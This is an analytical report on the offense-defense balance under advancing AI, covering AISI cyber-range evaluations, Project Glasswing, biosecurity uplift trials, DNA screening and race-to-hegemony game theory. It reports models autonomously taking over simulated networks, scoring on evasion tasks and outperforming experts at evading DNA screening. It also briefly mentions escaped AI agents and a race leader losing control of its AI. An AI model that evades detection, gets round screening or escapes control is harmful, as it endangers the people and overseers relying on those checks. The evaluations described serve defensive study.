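An organization that usually patches within a week is fairly safe if attackers need a month to exploit a vulnerability, but it is exposed almost every time if they need only a day. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organizations to patch within hours, which leaves them little time to check that the patch doesn't break something else.

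### Why software might end up favoring defense

Buterin expects developers to win this contest eventually. A developer with the same flaw-finding AI as the attackers can run it before releasing a program, when nobody outside has a copy to attack. Each fix then protects every user. If AI finds nearly all the flaws in a program, attackers will have few left to use, which is the late stage of the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe described.

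Duplicate security reports give this idea some support. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May 2026 that the private mailing list for security reports about its core had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. This suggests that attackers with those tools would find many of the flaws that defenders have found.

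*Formal verification* could go further. Programmers specify exactly what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. In 2009, researchers in Australia announced that they had verified seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI that could write such proofs with little human labor would make the method practical for much more software. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. It does not help if the specification is wrong, the hardware is faulty or an employee gives a password to a stranger.

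Much of the world's software is also old and may have no one left to fix it. A patch doesn't help a hospital machine that cannot accept updates. Even maintained projects often have too few people. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

A security fix can also fail to reach the people who need it. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but not in its released versions. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now very easy to find. An attacker who finds one has a public description of a flaw that can still be used against users.

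### Why organization matters

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a professor of science and technology studies at Cornell University, argued that it makes no sense to call cyberspace offense-dominant in general. She compared the value and cost of an operation for two particular adversaries, and found that costs depend mainly on how skillfully an organization manages complicated technology. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers have simpler goals. Causing precise physical damage can be expensive, and Slayton concluded that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders.

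In her view, the same AI model could favor defense at a well-run bank and offense at a neglected water company. Two reports from 2025 examine how AI affects the balance between offense and defense. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, considered changes in the systems that need protection and in attackers' incentives, as well as hacking tools. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, warned that emerging AI capabilities could tip the balance toward attackers.

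### How well AI can attack a network

The UK's AISI has since measured some of those capabilities by building simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and giving AI models the goal of taking them over without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

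| Range | Type of network | Model and publication date | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | Later version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Includes industrial control systems | Later version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
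| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The later version's rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models could easily differ that much over ten attempts each. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

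AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every 8 months, which implies nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year.

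Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. The two models succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limits. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI also capped the computing per task to keep the results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do.

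Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

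Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI's specialists were testing the best models every few months and still underestimated how soon one would. Their error is a bad sign for plans such as Toner's adaptation buffer, which work better if defenders can foresee a capability before it arrives.

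### What the tests leave out

None of these ranges had anyone defending it. The Last Ones also had no defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but there were no people or AI systems to investigate an intrusion and expel the attacker.

If a defending team had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping each step of a 32-step attack, an attacker who could perform every step perfectly would still finish only 19 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance per step, the attacker would finish 72 percent of the time. This calculation illustrates the attacker's dilemma, which depends on defenders responding quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack could begin after the staff had gone home and finish before they returned.

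One outside evaluation suggests that AI models have improved more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on individual tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

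Zero Energy was easier than a real company network in other ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and one protective feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside one. But Zero Energy also lacked the careless users and old machines that can make real networks easier to attack. AISI also thinks bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results, and it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

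Peter Haigh of the NCSC takes a middle position in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks autonomously. Most of his advice is familiar: disconnecting systems that do not need the internet, watching continuously for intruders, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. He says the necessary tools already exist, which fits Slayton's view that the outcome depends on whether organizations use them well.

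Attackers are already using AI outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. It does not say how much the AI contributed, so these cases cannot show whether the test results carry over to defended networks.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public experiment on the defensive side. Since April 2026, the company has let selected partners use Mythos to search important software for flaws. It also reports some of its own discoveries to open-source projects and publishes a ledger of these reports.

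*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical reading of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck. By November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which developers had fixed 217, or about 0.6 percent. Findings had grown by 11,813 and fixes by 15 in the previous two months. Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings and marked more than 1,600 as duplicates.

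These numbers overstate the failure. Only 7,349 of the findings were public, and developers had fixed about 3 percent of those. VulnCheck itself counted 442 officially catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, twice as many as the fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly repair flaws in their own products, and these repairs never appear in the ledger. So nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can say how much safer the project has made the software most people use.

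Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws, as far as VulnCheck knows. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But a successful defense would also keep the number low, because an attacker gains little from a flaw that most users have already patched.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of the findings that were checked were real. Of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanning service, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. They had yet to assess the other nine. This is one project, and people may disagree about whether a mistake is harmless or a security flaw. Still, each wrong report takes time that someone could spend repairing a real flaw.

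The number of reports is a problem even when the reports are good. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and was receiving about 70 by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a team can handle 20 a month and 70 arrive, the backlog grows by 600 in a year. Better tools for finding flaws would make the backlog grow faster. AI that could check reports and write reliable patches would shrink it, and so would more paid maintainers.

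Governments and companies have begun to pay for securing open-source software. In July the US government started Gold Eagle, a program to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and others have announced at least five similar projects. Secure open-source code is a public good, and several large users have decided to share its cost without anyone forcing them to.

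Some defenders now plan for break-ins they fail to prevent. Alex Hornberger, an official at the US Defense Information Systems Agency, wants less emphasis on patching and more on limiting the damage an intruder can do, for instance by dividing a network into small sections. "I can't protect everything," he says in MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. This approach suits catastrophic threats, since a society can survive many break-ins if none of them shuts down the whole power grid.

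### Who gets the strongest models first

Glasswing is also a test of giving defenders a head start. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* describes it as a way for some of the world's largest technology companies to address flaws before others can find them. OpenAI has two programs, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Its published results for Astra came from a version available through Daybreak, and the ordinary version has tighter limits.

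NCSC officials expect open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. With an average installation time of 55 days and the table's assumption, about 11 percent of machines would still lack a patch after four months and 4 percent after six. A head start of that length could therefore protect most users if the patches were ready at the start. Glasswing's ledger suggests that patches for open-source software, at least, are not ready that early.

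Limits on the strongest models can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Bianco (2026) warns in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models slow down security teams responding to an attack, while their opponents may be using AI without such limits. Hugging Face's use of an open model against OpenAI's escaped agents shows why defenders might want a system that no outside company can restrict.

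A few firms decide who gets early access to the best models, and a small hospital or a foreign government may have no way to challenge a refusal. Governments may take over that decision. In *Locked Down*, Leicht writes that American officials are considering limits on open models and on who may use frontier ones, and he fears that intelligence agencies or political appointees could end up in control. He wants security measures to distribute some power as well as concentrate it.

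This dependence is only partial, though. When AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in its own systems, every one found something worth fixing, and AISI believes that any recent language model would be useful to defenders. An organization that mainly fears criminals with open models can therefore do a lot with models that anyone can buy or download, but one that fears a government with its own frontier AI is more likely to need the gatekeepers' help.

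### A dangerous transition

The evidence for a dangerous transition is strong. In eight months, AI went from occasionally defeating a weak simulated network to reliably defeating a hardened one, while repairs to open-source software fell far behind the discovery of flaws. The evidence for a safer end state is more indirect. Developers can search their code for flaws before release, and hardened targets still held out against Astra in Irregular's tests. But nobody has shown that important programs are running out of serious flaws, and old systems will stay vulnerable until their owners replace or disconnect them.

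A hegemon would not obviously shorten this transition. It could delay the spread of the strongest models, as the gatekeepers already do, but it would still need maintainers to write patches and millions of organizations to install them. Individual governments can supply the money, staff and rules about old equipment that would help. If one successful cyberattack could cause a worldwide catastrophe, even a short period of exposure might justify tighter control of the models. The tests so far show that AI can take over one company's network, which is far less than a worldwide catastrophe.

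## Evidence from biological attack and defense

A developer who fixes a flaw in a program can send the fix to every user at almost no cost. Protection against disease takes longer to distribute because, although the disease spreads by itself, someone has to make and deliver every vaccine dose and air filter, and persuade people to use them.

### Why biology seems to favor attackers

People who expect AI to favor attackers often cite biology because of this difference. An infectious agent copies itself, so an attacker doesn't need enough of it to reach every victim. A disease's *reproduction number* is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. Measles has a reproduction number of roughly 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. If it is 15, then 100 cases lead to about 340,000 new ones in the third round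 of infection.

Travelers carry infections across borders, so a pathogen released in one place could eventually reach every country. Because defenders cannot know where a release will happen, they need protection in most places beforehand.

Making a dangerous new agent is still difficult. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reported that no published study had yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. Researchers had used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. To endanger people, a new virus would have to infect them, spread between them and resist treatment. The same AI tools can speed up work on vaccines and medicines.

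A contagious disease is also a poor weapon for most governments, because it can spread back to the country that released it. That gives them a reason for restraint that the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would not share.

### How layers of protection could stop an epidemic

Buterin's answer is to combine several imperfect protections. Buterin supposes that each would reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a certain factor:

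- cleaner air, through ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light, by a factor of 4;
- tests that tell people almost immediately that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, by a factor of 3;
- treatments that strengthen immune defenses in the nose, throat and lungs, by a factor of 1.5.

If the protections work independently, the factors multiply to 18. They would then reduce a disease's reproduction number from 15 to 15/18, or 0.83, and the disease would die out. An attack that initially infected 100 people would cause about 600 infections in total.

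The disease spreads, however, if the air measures reach only half of the places where people infect each other. Half of the transmission then continues as before and the other half falls to a quarter of its previous level, which leaves 0.5 + 0.125, or 62.5 percent of the original transmission. The factor for cleaner air drops from 4 to 1.6, the three factors multiply to 7.2, and the reproduction number is about 2.1.

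Even so, this weaker defense would be worth having. In the third round of infection, 100 initial cases would lead to about 900 new ones instead of 340,000. Health authorities would have much longer to develop a vaccine and distribute masks.

The share of transmission that the air measures must reach depends on how contagious the disease is. The following table assumes that testing and stronger immunity work as well as Buterin supposes.

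| Reproduction number without protection | With testing and stronger immunity only | Share of transmission that cleaner air must reach to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | None |
| 6 | 1.3 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 73% |
| 15 | 3.3 | 93% |
| 18 | 4.0 | 100% |

Cleaner air in schools, offices, hospitals and public transport might be enough against a moderately contagious disease, but almost every home would need it too if the disease were as contagious as measles.

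The factors also multiply only if the protections reach the same people. Suppose half the population has all three protections, the other half has none, and everyone mixes freely. If the protections reduce how many others an infected person infects, that number averages about 7.9, halfway between 15 and 0.83. A rich country could therefore protect its own buildings very well and still keep getting new cases from countries that had done nothing.

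### Whether the assumed factors are realistic

Buterin's factors are assumptions and not measurements. One way to check them is to work out what each protection would have to do.

In a room where the air mixes well, doubling the rate at which germs are removed or disabled halves their concentration. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, a fourfold reduction takes the equivalent of eight replacements an hour, and filters or ultraviolet lamps could supply the other six. This is a plausible goal for a classroom, but cleaning the air does less for two people talking face to face, because each breathes in what the other has just breathed out.

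A fourfold reduction in germs doesn't always cut infections fourfold. Under a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−dose), where a dose of 1 is the amount that infects about 63 percent of people. A brief exposure with a dose of 0.1 infects 9.5 percent, and cutting that dose to a quarter lowers this to 2.5 percent, nearly a fourfold reduction. But someone who lives with a patient might receive a dose of 3, which infects 95 percent, and a quarter of that still infects 53 percent. Cleaner air therefore gives the smallest proportional reduction in infections during the long, close exposures where a very contagious disease spreads most easily.

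**Testing and quarantine.** Cutting transmission by a factor of 3 means preventing two-thirds of it. If everyone who tests positive isolates completely, testing has to find them before they have caused a third of their expected transmission. If only 80 percent isolate, it has to find them before they have caused a sixth. If only 60 percent isolate, even detecting every infection immediately cannot cut transmission by more than a factor of 2.5. The achievable reduction therefore depends partly on whether people can afford to stay at home.

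**Stronger immunity.** The factor of 1.5 from immune treatments matters because the margin is small. If the treatments failed and everything else worked, the combined factor would be 12, and a disease that started at 15 would still spread.

**Early warning.** Buterin also wants sensors that can detect a virus nobody has seen before. The PCR tests widely used for Covid-19 cannot do this because they detect only known genetic sequences. *Metagenomic surveillance* instead sequences all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from a city or an airport, and searches it for anything new that is becoming more common.

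Early detection helps most against a disease that spreads before it makes people ill. But exponential growth limits how much extra warning better sensors can give. If cases double every three days, a system that detects a disease when one person in 100,000 is infected gives warning only about 20 days sooner than a system that detects it at one in 1,000. Those 20 days would be of little use unless masks were already in storage and officials had agreed on what to do.

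Respirators, which are masks that filter the air closely, could replace part of the missing protection. An N95 respirator must remove at least 95 percent of test particles. If a tenth of the air leaks in around the edges, the wearer breathes in about one-seventh as many germs as they would without it. But someone who wears it during only half of their exposure reduces the germs they breathe in by less than half.

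A government that had stored reusable respirators near the people who need them could hand them out in days, whereas installing filters and lamps in most buildings would probably take years. If each respirator cost $30, a stockpile for 100 million essential workers would cost $3 billion.

The full set of defenses would cost far more, but so would Bostrom's surveillance system. He estimated its cost at $140 per person per year, which comes to over $1 trillion a year worldwide. Spending that much on cleaner air, tests and masks would also reduce ordinary colds and flu. It would not require anyone to watch what people do at home, though a government that tracked every positive test would need limits on how it used the data.

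### Several agents at once

Advocates of monopoly worry about an attacker who releases several diseases at once. This is a serious problem for vaccines because each disease may need its own vaccine.

An attack with several agents at once is a smaller problem for general protections. A filter removes any particle of the right size, a respirator works without the virus being identified, and Buterin expects continuous sequencing to detect several new agents as well as it detects one. But more agents give an attacker more chances to find a weakness. If each of five agents had an independent 10 percent chance of defeating the defenses, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 41 percent. An agent that did not spread through the air would avoid the filters.

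Several diseases at once would also strain the same hospitals, laboratories and staff. These might be too overwhelmed to handle the cases that the general protections don't prevent, so those protections have to keep the number of cases low from the start.

### Mirror life, where scientists prefer a halt

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror organism, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms.

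Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines because they last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions. In a whole organism, those properties would be dangerous. Chan and colleagues report the hypothesis that mirror organisms could escape detection by the immune system and spread if someone released them. Many scientists fear that they could harm animals and plants as well as people, and air filters in buildings would not protect forests or wheat fields.

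In 2024, scientists therefore called for a halt to efforts to create mirror organisms rather than rely on building a defense. Buterin acknowledges that his calculation does not cover mirror life. He thinks mirror life could not produce the sudden, complete victory that *AI 2027* describes, and he finds it easier to see how people might defend against it. He does not explain how they would, and a slow catastrophe could still be irreversible.

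A halt is easier to maintain for mirror life than for known viruses. The work is still at an early stage and requires unusual skills, so funders, universities and scientific journals can refuse to support the few laboratories able to attempt it. Research on useful mirror molecules can continue. In the formula for yearly risk, N is still close to zero, and the halt is meant to keep it there.

Voluntary restraint may be enough to prevent the creation of mirror life today, but that could change if AI and automated laboratories made the work much easier. A professional norm can restrain scientists who care about their careers, but not a secret program or a future amateur who doesn't need a university. Mirror life is therefore the biological example that best supports the case for a hegemon in the long run.

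### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

How soon N rises for biology depends on how much AI helps people who lack the skills to make a dangerous biological agent. Researchers call this help *uplift*. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

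Language models make novices much better at biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

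AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result for written laboratory instructions. The odds that a non-expert would write a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

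Physical work is harder to learn from text. Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested 153 people with little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless.

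Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did seem to get further. For example, 69 percent of them grew human cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

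The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows careful technique.

### What the trial cannot show

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The participants' task was easier than a real attacker's because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine all the steps into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and 40 percent of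 those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, so a determined attacker might use the models better.

The models in the trial are also old, as OpenAI and Anthropic released new ones before it ended. AISI has since reported from its own studies that novices with access to AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This does not necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues. Some of their participants succeeded without AI, so success alone does not show how much AI contributed.

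When Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026, Hong and colleagues' trial was still the main randomized test of novices in a physical laboratory. Evidence about newer models comes mostly from written tests. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) uses 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 percent, and the other eight models scored between 34 and 47 percent. The best model could do much of this routine work but made many mistakes, and an error in one step can ruin those that follow.

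METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published one trial author's proposal to run such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million. The author considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and warns that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run than trials with novices.

Those experts may matter more, because a small improvement could be dangerous in the hands of a group that already has a laboratory and trained staff, while a large improvement might still leave a lone novice far from success. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can now run some biological design programs by themselves, which gives more people access to those programs and lets experts test far more designs.

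Forecasters also expect uplift for novices to have a limited effect on the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This would be consistent if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the risk and the risk from everyone else stayed the same. The estimate is only a judgment, and a doubled risk would still be very serious.

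The evidence suggests that far fewer people can now make a dangerous virus than can download a capable model. Nobody knows how long this will last. Defenders may have more time than they would if AI had already removed the need for practical skill, but many of the defenses they need would take years to put in place.

### Screening orders for DNA

A design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into physical DNA. Many laboratories buy DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Chan and colleagues consider this step a critical control point.

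DNA synthesis is in some respects a better place for a control than the AI model. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to make predictions about one of them. In one survey, 61.5 percent of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Nobody can recall copies of open-source tools once they are released, but a supplier can still refuse to make the DNA.

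Screening DNA orders has weaknesses. Suppliers have often checked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can help design a sequence that differs from a known one but has the same function. In one set of tests, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading screening. Suppliers will need methods that predict what a sequence does, and will have to update them as design tools improve. Laboratories can also buy benchtop DNA synthesizers, so the rules have to cover those machines too.

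Screening is a weakest-link good, so gaps in the rules that leave out even a few suppliers matter more than those suppliers' market share suggests. Suppose 95 of 100 suppliers screen their orders and stop 99 percent of dangerous ones. Someone who chose a supplier at random would succeed about 6 percent of the time, but someone who sought out one of the other five would always succeed.

That does not mean it needs a hegemon. The main measures differ in who has to take part and in what happens if a country refuses:

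| Measure | Who has to take part | Effect of one country's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air and respirators | Most building owners and residents | Its people stay exposed and carry infections abroad |
| Halt to mirror life | Every laboratory able to attempt it | One laboratory could undo the halt |
| Limits on AI design tools | Every developer | Anyone can download the tool |
| Screening of DNA orders | Every supplier of DNA or of machines that make it | Attackers can try to buy there |

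Suppliers need customers, equipment and a way to deliver their products, so a coalition of large markets could put pressure on those that don't screen. It could refuse to buy from them, stop selling them machines and chemicals, and help poorer countries pay for screening software. Most suppliers would have a strong reason to comply, and governments could pursue the few that did not. Near-universal rules would need some common enforcement. Chan and colleagues note that international efforts to prevent the misuse of biotechnology have suffered from too little money and weak enforcement, so signing a treaty would not be enough.

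These rules would do little against a government that makes its own DNA. A hegemon might be able to force that government to admit inspectors, but probably not if the government had nuclear weapons.

The case for compulsion would be stronger if cheap machines let anyone make long pieces of DNA at home without a supplier. Enforcers would then have to inspect private laboratories and perhaps homes, like the inspectors in Toner's uranium example. A hegemon would have more power to order those inspections, but it would have the same trouble finding the machines.

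## What it would take to become the hegemon, and what could go wrong

No state can yet order every other state to open its laboratories and data centers. To become a hegemon, a state would have to gain a large lead over its rivals and keep it, and they might go to war to prevent that. If it succeeded, its leaders could do more harm than the attackers it was meant to stop.

### The case for letting one side lead

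In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would give its first owners a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States to build it before China did. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

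Supporters of this strategy argue that someone will win the race, that cooperation with China is naive, and that a world led by a democracy would be freer than one led by an authoritarian state. A leading alliance could also keep the most dangerous models from spreading. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a deal to preserve today's balance of power would give up the chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

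Military superiority does not guarantee control, however. The American economy is more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Governments commit only a fraction of their resources to most wars because they have a limited interest in the result. A hegemon that policed laboratories everywhere would have to stay committed for decades. AI could do much of the inspecting, but voters and leaders would still have to be willing to use force against countries that refused inspection.

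### Why a bid for dominance invites attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing and argue that those premises make a race extremely dangerous. The first premise is that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage so large that even nuclear retaliation would no longer be a threat. The second is that governments know this and value their own survival above everything else.

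If both are true, a government that sees a rival close to building superintelligence faces a threat to its existence and has to act before the rival finishes, because afterwards it will be defenseless. It might attack data centers and chip factories with computer viruses, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the rival would not risk all-out nuclear war in response. In one war game about such a race, players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

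Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading state to avoid this danger, and a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the leader would have no reason to hurry. The leader might keep the project secret, but a project this large would be visible in its electricity use, construction sites, chip purchases and researchers' movements. Or the rivals might expect to win, but that would mean a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

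Rivals will keep up with the leader if their spies can steal its research. Better security could prevent that, but an attack may then be the only way left to stop the leader.

A state that avoided war might still lose control of its AI. This report assumes that AI obeys its owners, but a race makes that less likely to hold. To defeat every army and every other AI system, the winning system would probably have to improve extremely fast, because slower improvement would give rivals time to copy it or intervene. Methods of control that worked on a weaker version might fail on a far more capable one, and states in a race would have little time to develop new methods.

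The leader might also start a war. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. The first motive matters for misuse because a hegemon that wanted to limit the number of capable actors would have to keep its monopoly, by force if other states refused to close their projects.

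### Whether rivals could agree to hold back

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a cautious government still chooses to race. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, which could mean human extinction. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead. But if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

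They call this situation a *trust dilemma*. Each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too, but would rather race than be left behind. They illustrate it with numbers for how much each side values the possible results:

- If both hold back, each gets 10.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

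Whether racing is the better choice depends on the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they think the winner would probably suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who shared Aschenbrenner's hopes might set it at 12, and then racing would be better whatever the other side did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, the model used in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* from RAND, a think tank that advises the US government. Root (2026) also begins with competitive models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, but finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

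Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments want security rather than conquest. A ruler who wanted to dominate the world would place a high value on winning alone, and trust would not be enough to restrain them.

### Mutual sabotage as a barrier to dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that the threat of sabotage could keep any state from trying to dominate. Under this arrangement, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that saw a rival racing toward an AI monopoly would disable the rival's project. It could begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally destroy data centers.

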